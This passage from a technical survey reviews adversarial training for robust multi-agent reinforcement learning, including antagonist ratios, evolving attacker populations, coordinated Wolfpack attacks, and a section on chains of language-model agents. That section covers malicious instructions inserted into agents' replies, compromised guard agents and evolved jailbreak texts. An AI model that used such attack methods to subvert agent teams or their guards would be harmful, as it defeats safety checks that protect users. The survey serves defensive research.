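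Another remedy is to make the adversary act partly at random. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, arguing that existing methods often overfit to the altered observations used in training. They report that their teams withstood varied changes to observations in StarCraft II and driving tasks, and still performed very well when observations were unaltered.

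*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that approximating or listing worst-case threats takes a lot of computation and can itself reduce robustness, so it proposes a method that trains no adversary.

### Better approximations of the minimum

A learned adversary can only overestimate a policy's guarantee, so some researchers look for an estimate that is never too high. *ROMAX* (2021) does this in M3DDPG's setting. It uses a convex relaxation, which replaces a neural network with a simpler problem that allows every output the network could produce and possibly some others. The worst case of the simpler problem is easier to find and can't be better than the true one, so it gives a guaranteed lower bound. The method also considers more than nearby actions, but a loose bound could make the team overcautious. The paper reports significantly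 better results than its baselines in several mixed tasks.

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) obtains a theoretical lower bound for games whose transition probabilities may differ from those in training. Its algorithm can't sample from the true worst case because finding it requires values it hasn't learned yet. It therefore uses an optimistic estimate to guide the policies and a pessimistic one to construct an approximate worst-case environment. To improve its model at step h, the algorithm follows that environment for the first h − 1 steps and then samples one step from the ordinary environment. This lets it collect data in the states that a harmful environment would lead to. The method assumes that the ordinary environment has a simple linear structure, which may not hold in tasks such as SMAC.

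*Taming the Adversary* (2026) tries to make training more stable. It notes that in Pinto and colleagues' method the adversary can learn faster than the robot, producing overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Its method instead scores both sides by the robot's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbances. An adversary that doubles the size of its disturbances must therefore cause more than four times the cost to improve its score. This work involves a single robot rather than a team.

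*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) gives each agent in a multi-agent game its own learned adversary and proves that its algorithm converges. According to the paper, this basic version doesn't necessarily perform well in practical environments. The practical version adds neural networks and several standard techniques to help them learn, so the proof is weaker evidence about the version people would use.

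Simple gradient steps remain common. Amato says MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer algorithms often do better, but *SAJA* (2025) still includes M3DDPG among the defences it tests its attacks on. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) uses a similar idea for agents that don't know one another's rewards. Each agent assumes its adversaries act to lower its reward. It takes one gradient step that improves the team's actions and another that makes the adversaries' actions worse for the agent.

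Small games allow a stricter test, in which the adversary is assumed to play optimally. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) trained policies on 100,000 randomly played episodes that covered every possible course of the game, then evaluated them against such an adversary. Its method had the highest worst-case return of the three it compared, averaged over five games. Tasks the size of SMAC have too many possible courses of play to check, so researchers have to train an attacker instead. The return a team earns against that attacker is only an upper limit on its worst-case return.

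## How many adversaries to train with

One way to prepare a team for hostile members is to replace some of its members with adversaries during training. The trainer has to decide how many to replace. In the example with two plans, the loyal agents learn the joint plan if the trainer replaces nobody, and the pair plan if the trainer always replaces the third agent. If the trainer replaces two agents, the remaining one can't carry out either plan and earns 0 whatever it does, so it can't learn anything from its rewards.

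### A fixed share of antagonists

*Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor et al., 2020) proposed the Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS), which turns a cooperative task into a zero-sum game between two groups. Protagonists are the team's ordinary members and earn the team's reward, r. Antagonists stand in for faulty or hijacked members and earn −r. The antagonist ratio is the fraction of agents that are antagonists, so two antagonists in a team of eight give a ratio of 0.25.

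Training a separate group of antagonists for every possible combination of failures would take too long. In a team of eight with a ratio of 0.5, each agent could face 35 different groups of four antagonists. ARTS instead gives each position in the team one protagonist policy and one antagonist policy, so a team of eight needs only 16 policies. Each round of training has four steps:

1. ARTS picks the required number of positions at random.
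2. Antagonist policies control those positions for one episode, and protagonist policies control the others.
3. A central critic, which sees the full state and everyone's actions, updates its estimate of the protagonists' return.
4. The protagonists that took part adjust their policies to raise this estimate, and the antagonists that took part adjust theirs to lower it.

Both sides therefore learn at the same time from the same episodes. Only the antagonists can tell who is on which side, so the protagonists need behaviour that works with any mixture of partners.

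Phan and colleagues tested ARTS in a simulated factory with a 5 × 5 grid of machines. Each agent is an item that must complete four tasks at the machines and then reach the exit within 50 time steps. The team earns 1 for each completed task and 1 for each item that leaves, and loses 0.1 per time step for each unfinished item. Items travel along conveyor belts and can share a position only at certain hubs, so an antagonist can do harm just by blocking other items.

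The teams had four or eight agents and trained at antagonist ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They learned with QMIX or with independent deep Q-learning (DQN), in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. A team with more antagonists has fewer members earning rewards, so Phan and colleagues compared completion rates (the share of protagonists that finished) instead of returns.

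When protagonists were tested with antagonists from other training runs, teams trained without antagonists never had a completion rate above 50% if antagonists filled at least three-quarters of the positions. Among teams of eight, DQN protagonists trained at an antagonist ratio of 0.75 finished more than 60% of the time when antagonists filled at least half the positions. But QMIX protagonists finished more than half the time at test ratios up to 0.5 even when trained without antagonists, so ordinary training gave some protection.

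In teams of eight, protagonists trained at a ratio of 0.75 did worse with partners that had trained purely for cooperation. Phan and colleagues suggest that these protagonists behave conservatively because they can't tell cooperative partners from antagonists. They try to avoid every other agent, which helps against an antagonist that tries to block them but wastes time among cooperative partners. In a 2023 dissertation, Phan writes that a high ratio protects against many antagonists but gives rather poor results in a cooperative team. With a well-chosen ratio, the best-case results were competitive with those of ordinary training.

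Antagonists can also affect how well a team learns the task. DQN teams of eight that trained without antagonists never got an item through the factory, so DQN's success at a ratio of 0.75 can't come only from greater robustness. At that ratio, six of the eight agents are antagonists and only two are trying to complete the task, which may make it easier for each of the two to learn which of its actions earned the reward.

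Phan and colleagues also tried the extreme case of one protagonist against a team of antagonists. A max-min learner would have to find the antagonists' most harmful joint action at every step, and seven antagonists with six actions each have 279,936 joint actions. Phan and colleagues' method, QMixMax, trains the antagonists with QMIX, so each can choose its own best action separately and the search covers only 42 values.

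QMixMax's protagonists performed badly in every test. They learned slightly faster than the others for the first 1,000 episodes, but their performance fell sharply after 3,000. Phan's dissertation treats this as a sign that a very high antagonist ratio makes the game too hard to learn. However, in a team of four, a ratio of 0.75 also leaves only one protagonist, and QMIX protagonists trained at that ratio did well. QMixMax's antagonists were better than QMIX's at making other teams fail, so their strength may matter as much as their number.

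### Antagonists as a test suite

Trained antagonists can also be used to test other teams. The tester replaces random members of a team with antagonists and measures how often the remaining members fail to finish, which Phan and colleagues call the flaw probability. The tester doesn't need access to the team's networks. QMixMax's antagonists produced the highest flaw probability for teams of four, at 0.67, and DQN antagonists trained at 0.75 produced the highest for teams of eight, at 0.71. Agents that acted at random produced the lowest for both sizes.

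The comparison with random agents is less convincing because random agents replaced half the team, while the trained antagonists replaced at least three-quarters. Some of the tested teams would also have failed without any antagonists, including the DQN teams of eight that never finished an item. A high flaw probability therefore doesn't show how much harm the antagonists caused. Phan and colleagues add that a team may be faulty even if the test finds no flaws.

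### A random share of antagonists

A fixed ratio is hard to choose if nobody knows how many members will fail. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed RADAR, which varies the ratio during training. RADAR trains in phases of ten episodes and draws a new ratio uniformly between 0 and 1 for each phase. It chooses the antagonists' positions separately for each episode. The protagonists update their policies after odd-numbered phases, and the antagonists update theirs after even-numbered ones.

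Most centralised critics need a fixed number of agents because their networks have a fixed number of inputs. RADAR avoids this by using the simplest form of value decomposition, a sum, separately for each side:

sum of the protagonists' parts ≈ (n / N) × G,
sum of the antagonists' parts ≈ −(n / N) × G.

Here N is the number of agents, n is the number of protagonists in the episode, and G is the protagonists' return. Because a sum can have any number of terms, the teams can change size. Phan and colleagues include the factor n / N so that episodes with few antagonists don't get too much weight in training.

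RADAR adds no settings for users to tune, whereas ARTS needs a ratio. RADAR draws all ratios with equal probability, a choice that gives a team as much practice with a hostile majority as with a hostile minority, although a minority may be the more likely threat. Under the paper's rounding formula, a team of four gets one, two, three or four antagonists with equal probability, and almost never none. Unless the code rounds differently, the agents get almost no practice as a fully loyal team.

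Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in the factory, with teams of 4 and 16, and in a predator-prey task with 4 or 8 predators. A predator catches its prey by moving onto the same cell while another predator is in sight. They compared RADAR with three ordinary cooperative methods and with M3DDPG. They trained each method 20 times, for 40,000 episodes per run.

The test partners were agents prepared in advance in other training runs. In the cooperation test, the partners were cooperative and filled half the team. In the failure tests, they were antagonists and filled a quarter, half or three-quarters of the positions. A method's worst-case score was its lowest score across all these tests.

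| Task | RADAR's worst-case score | RADAR's score in the cooperation test |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 4 predators | Similar to ordinary methods | Slightly below ordinary methods |
| Predator-prey, 8 predators | Best | Slightly below ordinary methods |
| Factory, 4 agents | Best | Slightly below ordinary methods |
| Factory, 16 agents | Best | Best |

M3DDPG came last on both measures in all four tasks. Phan and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that all other agents are hostile, which left it with very few rewards to learn from. The ordinary methods had especially poor worst-case scores in the 16-agent factory, although one might expect a larger team to have more spare capacity when members fail.

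In the factory, Phan and colleagues also compared RADAR with versions that used a fixed ratio of antagonists. With four agents, a ratio of 0 did better on average than 0.5, but with 16 agents doing the same kind of tasks, 0.5 was clearly better. RADAR was always best or second best. With 16 agents, it beat the version trained without antagonists even in tests without antagonists. The version with a single protagonist again improved fastest at first and then declined, as the antagonists learned to stall the protagonist.

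The number of antagonists doesn't explain all of RADAR's success. A version with random ratios but no value decomposition did worse than RADAR and most of the fixed-ratio versions. The choice of test partners may also have helped RADAR, because Phan and colleagues trained them with fixed-ratio versions of RADAR. RADAR's protagonists had practised against similarly trained antagonists, while teams from the ordinary methods were trained without antagonists. The worst-case score covers only the prepared tests, not a new adversary trained against each team.

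### Taking turns or learning at once

ARTS updates both sides after every episode, whereas RADAR trains them alternately. Rahman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *AdverSAR*, also alternated, following Pinto and colleagues. They studied two robots that search a 20 × 20 grid for missing targets while one adversary tries to delay them. They hypothesized that alternating would make the searchers more effective than training both sides together.

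In the main version, the searchers earn a reward for entering cells that neither has visited, and the adversary earns one when the searchers return to cells they have already covered. Rahman and colleagues trained the agents on one map and tested them on another, with two sets of target locations. They measured the average number of time steps the searchers needed to find the targets, up to a limit of 18,000.

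| Training | Test | Time steps, first set of targets | Time steps, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two searchers | Two searchers | 1,625 | 1,302 |
| Three searchers | Two searchers and an adversary | Over 18,000 | Over 18,000 |
| Two searchers and an adversary, rewards based on target locations | Two searchers and an adversary | Over 18,000 | Over 18,000 |
| Two searchers and an adversary, rewards based on coverage | Two searchers and an adversary | 290 | 789 |

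These experiments don't test the hypothesis, because none of them trained both sides at once. The last two rows compare reward designs. With rewards based on target locations, the searchers went to where the targets had been during training.

The benefit of training with an adversary is also unclear. The team in the second row had trained with three searchers, and the third had covered the part of the map where the targets were. The team in the last row had always searched with two, so it may have done better simply because it didn't depend on a third. Testing the team from the first row against the adversary would have helped show whether this was the reason. The last team was also faster with an adversary present than the first team was without one, which suggests it had become better at searching in general. Rahman and colleagues didn't test it without an adversary, so the results don't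 show how this training affects performance in normal operation.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, treats simultaneous training as the limiting case of alternating training, in which each turn lasts only one or a few updates. Simultaneous training uses data efficiently, since both sides can learn from the same episodes, but it can be less stable because each side's opponent keeps changing. AdverSAR's algorithm is close to this limit because it updates the searchers and then the adversary from stored experience, without running new episodes in between. RADAR, by contrast, runs ten new episodes before each side's turn.

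The order of updates can affect whether training is stable, as a small game shows. Suppose the team chooses a number x, the adversary chooses a number y, and the team's payoff is x × y. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, where neither side can gain by changing its own number. They start at x = 1 and y = 0, and each repeatedly changes its number by half the slope of its own payoff. If they move at the same time, they spiral outwards and are about 3 units from the equilibrium after ten rounds. If the adversary moves after the team in each round, they circle the equilibrium without reaching it, and never end a round more than 1.2 units away.

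In some other games, both procedures converge. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that taking turns converges much faster than updating simultaneously near the solution if each side's payoff curves steadily away from a single best choice. Neural network policies generally don't meet this condition. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) notes that most theory covers simultaneous updates because they are simpler to analyse, even though taking turns is more natural in practice. This theory makes Rahman and colleagues' hypothesis plausible, but testing it would require training the same team both ways with the same amount of data. Comparing ARTS with RADAR wouldn't settle it, because they also differ in how they set the ratio and estimate values.

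### Adjusting the number during training

A trainer can also start with few failures and add more as the team improves. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2022) tests this with faulty agents instead of hostile ones. Each agent is faulty for a whole episode with probability α, the crash rate. In a simple task, two agents have to touch two buttons, and a faulty agent stands still. When one agent was faulty, a partner trained without crashes touched the nearer button and then wandered about, while a partner trained with crashes touched both buttons.

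In StarCraft battles, faulty agents acted at random. Zhao and colleagues compared fixed crash rates, a rate that rose steadily to 10%, and an adaptive rate that changed after each episode:

new α = α + ρ × (I − α).

Here, I is 1 if the team's performance reaches a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and ρ controls how fast the rate changes. The table shows the percentage of battles won on two of the four maps, averaged over five training runs.

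| Crash rate in training | 3 Stalkers, 1% crash rate in test | 3 Stalkers, 10% | 8 Marines, 1% | 8 Marines, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 56.9 | 94.1 | 71.6 |
| Fixed at 1% | 84.8 | 72.0 | 86.9 | 65.6 |
| Fixed at 10% | 86.9 | 74.8 | 90.0 | 78.0 |
| Rising to 10% | 84.4 | 74.7 | 94.1 | 72.3 |
| Adaptive | 88.6 | 79.2 | 94.2 | 81.1 |

With a 1% crash rate, all eight Marines work properly in about 92% of battles, so this column is close to normal operation. Training at a fixed rate of 1% lowered the win rate there by 7 points and didn't help at the higher crash rate either. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this map is easy enough for a team with ordinary training to handle rare crashes, so adding a few during training mostly introduces noise.

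On the Stalker map, training with crashes raised the win rate by 17–22 points in the 1% test, although no agent crashes in about 97% of those battles. Most of this gain must therefore have come from learning the task better rather than from coping with crashes. Results on this map also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 points for ordinary training.

The adaptive method had the highest win rates, but part of its advantage came from discarding draws in which the share of faulty agents exceeded α. Without this step, its win rate in the 10% test fell to 71.6% on the Stalker map, no better than a fixed rate of 10%, and to 78.6% on the Marine map, about the same as the fixed rate. Avoiding episodes with too many failures may therefore matter as much as adapting the rate. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the adaptive method's threshold and ρ but tried only three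 fixed rates. Depending on the threshold and ρ, the win rate in the 10% test on the Stalker map ranged from 65% to 79%.

The most dangerous number of adversaries also depends on their goal. *Learning to Contest* trained six-agent teams with up to four free-riders, instead of up to two as in its main tests, and these teams were about as hard to exploit as before. A lone free-rider was the worst case, with an exploitation score of 1.13–1.60. Groups of two or more scored close to 1 because fewer cooperating agents left less to take. Agents that aim to cause failure can do more harm in larger groups. Peng and colleagues found that several neutral agents attacked more effectively than one on all three StarCraft maps where they varied the number. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that defences trained against attacks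 on one agent at a time leave teams vulnerable when an adversary attacks several members together.

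## Varied and coordinated attackers in training

A team that trains against one attacker may learn to beat only that attacker, as Gleave and colleagues' runner did. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, found a similar weakness in StarCraft. On a SMAC map with nine units a side, they trained one team normally and another alongside a single learned attacker, following Pinto and colleagues. The second team did no better than the first against attackers new to both, with each team winning about 35% of its battles.

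In the example with two plans, loyal agents trained only against an attacker that openly stays away can still be fooled by one that sets off and then stops short. If training had used both attackers equally often, trusting the third agent's movements would have earned 6 against the first and 0 against the second, an average of 3, compared with 6 for the pair plan. The weakness would therefore have shown up before deployment.

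Yuan and colleagues' method, ROMANCE, therefore trains a team against a changing collection of attackers.

### Attacks on a budget

A ROMANCE attacker makes an agent carry out a different action from the one it planned. The attacker has a budget of K replacements per battle, between 4 and 8 in the main experiments, and a replacement counts only if it differs from the planned action. Like Pinto and colleagues' cap on force, the budget keeps the attacker from becoming too strong for the team to learn anything.

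At each time step, the attacker observes the full state and its remaining budget, then picks one victim or waits. The chosen victim always takes the action to which its own network assigns the lowest value. In Lin and colleagues' tests, this rule did nearly as much harm as a learned adversarial policy. It also limits an attacker facing five units to six choices per time step. The attacker's reward is the negative of the team's.

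An attacker with a budget tends to use it up too early. ROMANCE discourages this by penalising the attacker for departing from a reference habit of mostly waiting. The attacker then makes each choice with a probability proportional to

(reference probability of the choice) × exp(Q / λ),

where Q is the value the attacker expects from the choice and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is one possible victim and the reference habit is to attack 10% of the time. If attacking and waiting have equal values, the attacker attacks 10% of the time. For it to attack half the time, attacking must be worth about 2.2λ more than waiting.

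### Keeping the attackers different

ROMANCE trains several attackers together and rewards them for choosing different victims in the same situation. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when all the attackers choose victims with the same probabilities. With two attackers, the divergence reaches its maximum of 1 bit when their choices never overlap, for example when one always strikes the healing unit while the other always strikes a marine. A weight, α, sets the importance of this difference relative to the harm the attackers do. The divergence covers only whom the attackers strike and when, because the shortcut fixes what the victim then does.

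Attackers that learn together can still drift away from a tactic, and the team may then forget how to handle it. ROMANCE therefore also keeps an archive of attackers from earlier in training. Each generation has five steps:

1. ROMANCE selects attackers from the archive, favouring those that lower the team's return most.
2. It trains them further while the team's policies stay fixed.
3. It compares each resulting attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If the two differ enough, it adds the new one. Otherwise it keeps one of the two at random.
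4. If the archive is over its size limit, it deletes the oldest attacker.
5. It trains the team, using QMIX, while the attackers stay fixed.

An attacker's strength matters in the first two steps but not in the third and fourth, so a strong attacker can be dropped from the archive because it is old or resembles another. The team also learns to do well on average over the attackers it meets, so ROMANCE doesn't strictly optimize for a max-min policy. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to false messages, with a separate attacker for each sender.

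### How well ROMANCE protects a team

Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with four other ways of training a QMIX team, with five training runs per method. One alternative exposed the team to random attacks. Another used a single learned attacker, and a third used several learned attackers that started from different random networks but were not rewarded for differing from one another. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over six SMAC maps.

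| Training | No attack | Random attacks | New learned attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 75 | 32 |
| With random attacks | 96 | 76 | 53 |
| With one learned attacker | 87 | 69 | 58 |
| With several learned attackers | 94 | 80 | 70 |
| ROMANCE | 96 | 83 | 83 |

Teams trained against one learned attacker performed worse than ordinary teams, both without attacks and under random attacks. Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss without attacks to pessimism, because this method prepares the team for the worst case. ROMANCE caused no such loss on average.

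The last column favours ROMANCE because the new attackers came from extra runs of ROMANCE's own procedure, so its teams had already trained against similar ones. Random attacks avoid this problem, and against them ROMANCE was only 3 points ahead of training with several learned attackers. That difference was statistically significant on just one of the six maps.

On one map, when an attacker drew away a Marauder, one of the team's stronger units, the ordinary team attacked the enemy without it. The ROMANCE team retreated and waited for the Marauder to rejoin. Later in the battle, when an attack on the healing unit left some of the ROMANCE team's marines close to death, healthy marines moved in front to protect them.

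A team may face more attacks in deployment than in training. Yuan and colleagues tested this on a map with five units per side, after training with an attack budget of 8. The table again shows the percentage of battles won.

| Budget in the test | Ordinary training | Several learned attackers | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.2 | 81.7 | 89.9 |
| 8 | 26.7 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 42.5 | 66.7 |
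| 14 | 2.8 | 14.0 | 41.5 |

ROMANCE outperformed the other methods at every budget, but six extra replacements halved its win rate. A team's robustness score therefore means little unless the attack budget is reported with it. Designers have to guess how many attacks to prepare for, and Yuan and colleagues leave the problem of choosing a training budget automatically to future work.

### Striking the helpers

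The ROMANCE team's tactics depend on healthy teammates being free to help a unit under attack. Lee and colleagues' Wolfpack attack interferes with that help by striking one agent first and then the teammates most likely to respond.

The attack picks its first victim at random and forces it to take the action that most lowers Q_tot, the team's central estimate of its future reward. To find the teammates likely to help the victim, it calculates how one learning update in response to this drop would change each teammate's action values. It converts the values before and after the update into action probabilities and selects the teammates whose probabilities change most. Over the next few time steps, it forces harmful actions on all of these teammates at once. Agents don't update their networks during the battle, so the attack's predictions may be wrong and it may select teammates that were not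 going to help.

The attack also chooses when to begin. A Transformer neural network, trained on recorded battles, predicts future states and observations. The attack uses these predictions to estimate how much Q_tot would fall if the attack began at each of the next 20 time steps, and it is more likely to begin at steps with larger falls. The lower the temperature, T, the stronger this preference. Suppose the attack can begin only at two moments, now, with a predicted fall of 2, or later, with a predicted fall of 1. The probability that it begins now is almost 100% at T = 0.1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 52% at T = 10.

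Lee and colleagues count the budget in attack steps, meaning time steps in which an attack takes place:

attack steps = number of Wolfpack attacks × (follow-up steps + 1).

Two Wolfpack attacks, each with an initial step and three follow-up steps, take 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 attack steps, but each follow-up step can target several agents. On the largest map, where the attack selects four helpers, one attack can replace 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 actions, and two can replace 26. A ROMANCE attacker targets one agent at a time, so it can replace only 8 actions in 8 attack steps.

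### How well WALL protects a team

WALL, the matching defence, trains a team with an ordinary value decomposition method while Wolfpack attacks disrupt its battles. The attack uses the team's value estimates, so it changes as the team learns. Lee and colleagues compared WALL with earlier methods on the six maps that Yuan and colleagues had used. All the teams began with the same amount of ordinary QMIX training. The table shows the average percentage of battles won.

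| Training | No attack | Random attacks | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| With random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| With one learned attacker | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| With several learned attackers | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Wolfpack attacks did much more harm than ROMANCE's attackers to every team except WALL's. Part of the reason may be that Wolfpack attacks replaced more actions. On two of the maps, a Wolfpack attack selects only one helper, so it replaces no more actions than a ROMANCE attacker with the same number of attack steps. On one of these maps, with three marines a side, the ordinary team won 31% of battles under Wolfpack attacks and 67% against ROMANCE's attackers. On the other, where three Stalkers face three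 Zealots, it won 84% under Wolfpack attacks and 72% against ROMANCE's attackers. The gap was much wider on the map with eight marines a side, where a Wolfpack attack selects three helpers. The team won 11% of battles there under Wolfpack attacks and 71% against ROMANCE's attackers. Coordination can make an attack more harmful, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the extra harm it caused.

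WALL's 93.4% win rate under Wolfpack attacks comes from a test that closely resembles its training, although the attackers came from separate runs. Its result against ROMANCE's attackers is more impressive because WALL had not trained against them. Its win rate was still 6 percentage points higher than that of ROMANCE, which had trained against attackers of that kind.

However, WALL's teams had more practice under attack. On the largest map, they trained with up to four Wolfpack attacks per battle, which could replace 52 actions, while ROMANCE's original settings for that map allow 8 replacements. Lee and colleagues tuned WALL's settings for each map but took the other methods' settings from their original papers. A fairer comparison would give ROMANCE the same number of replacements and tune its settings for each map, although that many replacements might make its training fail.

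Under Wolfpack attacks, ROMANCE did no better than training with random attacks. Lee and colleagues found similar results when they replaced QMIX with VDN or with QPLEX, a more flexible form of value decomposition. Teams trained with random attacks had win rates of 61.5% with VDN and 53.2% with QPLEX, compared with 57.9% and 50.8% for ROMANCE. These differences are small, and results on some maps varied widely between runs. ROMANCE's attackers vary only in which single agent they attack and when, so its teams never trained against an attack on several agents at once.

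Absolute win rates also differ between laboratories. On the map with five units a side, an ordinary QMIX team won 27% of battles against ROMANCE's attackers in Yuan and colleagues' tests and 54% in Lee and colleagues' tests, although both papers used a nominal budget of 8. Either Lee and colleagues' attackers were weaker or their ordinary teams were stronger, so a win rate from one paper can't serve as a baseline for the other.

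In a newer paper from the same group, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks designed to lower value estimates don't capture what happens when agents can no longer coordinate. Their method, IBAL, repeatedly splits the team into two groups and tries to minimise the mutual information between them. It hides the parts of the first group's observations that reveal most about the second group's actions, and replaces actions to make the two groups' choices less closely related. In a StarCraft battle with eight agents, for example, it hid 35 observation features from one agent, five for each of its seven teammates, most of which showed where those teammates were. Lee, Kang and colleagues report that teams trained with IBAL outperformed earlier robust teams under a range of attacks, and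 also when some agents were missing.

### Teams of language models

Language models can also work as a team by passing text to one another. If an attacker inserts a malicious instruction into one agent's reply, every agent that reads the reply may act on it. Many systems use a separate guard agent to check messages, but an attacker that compromises the guard removes the protection. In *Evo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train the working agents themselves to resist attacks.

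The team is a chain of three agents that share the same weights. One analyses a problem, one solves it and one checks the answer. In each episode, the training procedure picks an agent at random and inserts attack text into its reply and the replies of all the agents after it. The team receives a reward of 1 if the final response is safe and another 0.5 if it is correct, with penalties for unsafe or incorrect responses.

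An evolutionary procedure maintains a pool of attack texts. It randomly alters and recombines them, tests the results on the team and keeps those that succeed. The attackers aren't trained with reinforcement learning, and the procedure, unlike ROMANCE, doesn't reward them for differing from one another.

Pan and colleagues tested teams built from models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The first three rows show the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three public collections of harmful requests, so lower is better. Higher is better in the last two rows.

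| Test | 1.5 billion, before | 1.5 billion, after | 3 billion, before | 3 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV attacks | 22.6 | 17.4 | 51.7 | 46.5 |
| HarmBench attacks | 69 | 48 | 76 | 68 |
| MultiJail attacks | 17 | 13 | 43 | 36 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 43 | 48 | 57 | 60 |
| Creative writing score | 8.2 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 15.2 |

Attacks succeeded less often after training in all six comparisons, but the trained teams still failed often. Nearly half of the HarmBench attacks succeeded against the smaller models. The evidence that training also improved ordinary performance is weak, because the mathematics test had only 100 problems and the gains of five and three correct answers could be due to chance.

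Pan and colleagues don't compare the evolving pool with a fixed one, so the gains may come simply from practice with attack texts. The test attacks also came from existing collections. An attacker that kept adapting to the finished team might do better, as Xue and colleagues' adversary did when they retrained it against their message filter.

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the same group's next method, lets the attackers adapt more. They are language models trained by reinforcement learning at the same time as the defenders. They are first trained on about 4,000 worked examples so that their early attacks are not trivial. The defenders earn rewards for their own responses as well as for the team's final output, because otherwise an agent that gave an unsafe response would earn the full reward whenever its teammates corrected it. Safety counts twice as much as the task in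 the first half of training, and the weights are reversed in the second.

Each agent learns from the difference between its own reward and its side's average. The published formula implies that this average covers a single episode. If so, the attackers have almost nothing to learn from, because they all earn the same reward when the final output is unsafe, apart from a small reward for correct formatting. The code may average over more episodes.

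The tests covered three kinds of attack: giving one agent a malicious character, altering the messages between agents and altering the user's instructions. Pan and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of attacks succeeded against their teams, compared with up to 38.33% against the alternatives. Accuracy on reasoning tasks rose by up to 3.67 percentage points. These figures are extremes and don't show the average improvement.

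No clearly stronger successor for whole teams has appeared yet. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many newer methods that train language-model attackers and defenders together, but most of them protect a single model. One of the methods, TriPlay-RL (2026), trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator that judges safety. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists interaction between agents as one of the underexplored parts of research on evolved attacks.

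### Variety or strength

Zong and colleagues attribute the value of many attackers to their variety, which keeps a defender from overfitting to one of them. But the StarCraft methods usually change the attackers' variety and strength together. ROMANCE's attackers behaved more diversely than a population that merely started from different random networks, and on the map with three marines a side they were also better at making a team lose. ROMANCE's advantage over training against such a population could come from either the variety or the strength of its attackers.

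Yuan and colleagues' test of the weight α comes closer to separating them. On the map with Stalkers and Zealots, teams did worse when α was 0 or 0.01, which gave the attackers little or no reward for being different. Larger weights all gave similar results. This supports training against varied attackers, but only on one map, and the reward for being different may also have helped the attackers find stronger attacks.

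Lee and colleagues changed Wolfpack so that its first victim was the agent whose forced action would lower Q_tot most, rather than a random agent. On the largest map, this made the attack slightly stronger, but teams trained against it were less robust than teams trained against the original. They attribute the difference to the variety that random selection brings. However, the test attack also chose its first victim at random, so the teams trained with random victims were tested on the same kind of attack they had trained against.

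Other changes to Wolfpack suggest that stronger attacks train more robust teams. Attacking the nearest teammates instead of the likely helpers did less harm, and teams trained against this version were less robust. Random timing had the same effect. Choosing both the helpers and the timing at random made the attack more varied, but the resulting teams were much less robust. The best temperature for choosing when to attack was 0.5, the second highest of the four values tried. Attacks always came at similar moments when the temperature was very low, and often missed the important moments when it was high.

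Training also suffers when the attackers are too strong. On the map with eight marines a side, teams learned best with three helpers under attack and two Wolfpack attacks per battle, and did worse with more of either. Phan and colleagues' lone protagonist also learned less well when its antagonists became too good at stopping it.

Random attacks are more varied than those of a single learned attacker, but weaker. Training against either gave similar protection against new attackers of ROMANCE's kind. Average win rates were 53% with random attacks and 58% with a single learned attacker in Yuan and colleagues' tests, and 77% and 78% in Lee and colleagues'. Under Wolfpack attacks, random training was better by 11 points. It also doesn't require training an attacker, so it is an easy baseline to run, and any more elaborate method should have to beat it.

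The best-performing methods train against attackers that are both strong and varied, but none of these experiments changes strength or variety while keeping the other fixed. Researchers could do so by assembling two collections of attackers, one in which the attackers behave alike and one in which they differ. Both collections would reduce a frozen team's win rate by the same amount, with the same number of replaced actions. The researchers would then train a new team against each collection and test both teams against attackers produced by a third method, so that neither team had trained against them.

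## Acting without knowing who the adversary is

A team that has practised against many attackers still has to work out during the task whether it is facing one. In the example with two plans, the team should use the joint plan if the third agent is loyal and the pair plan if it is hostile. Game theorists model this uncertainty as a Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967.

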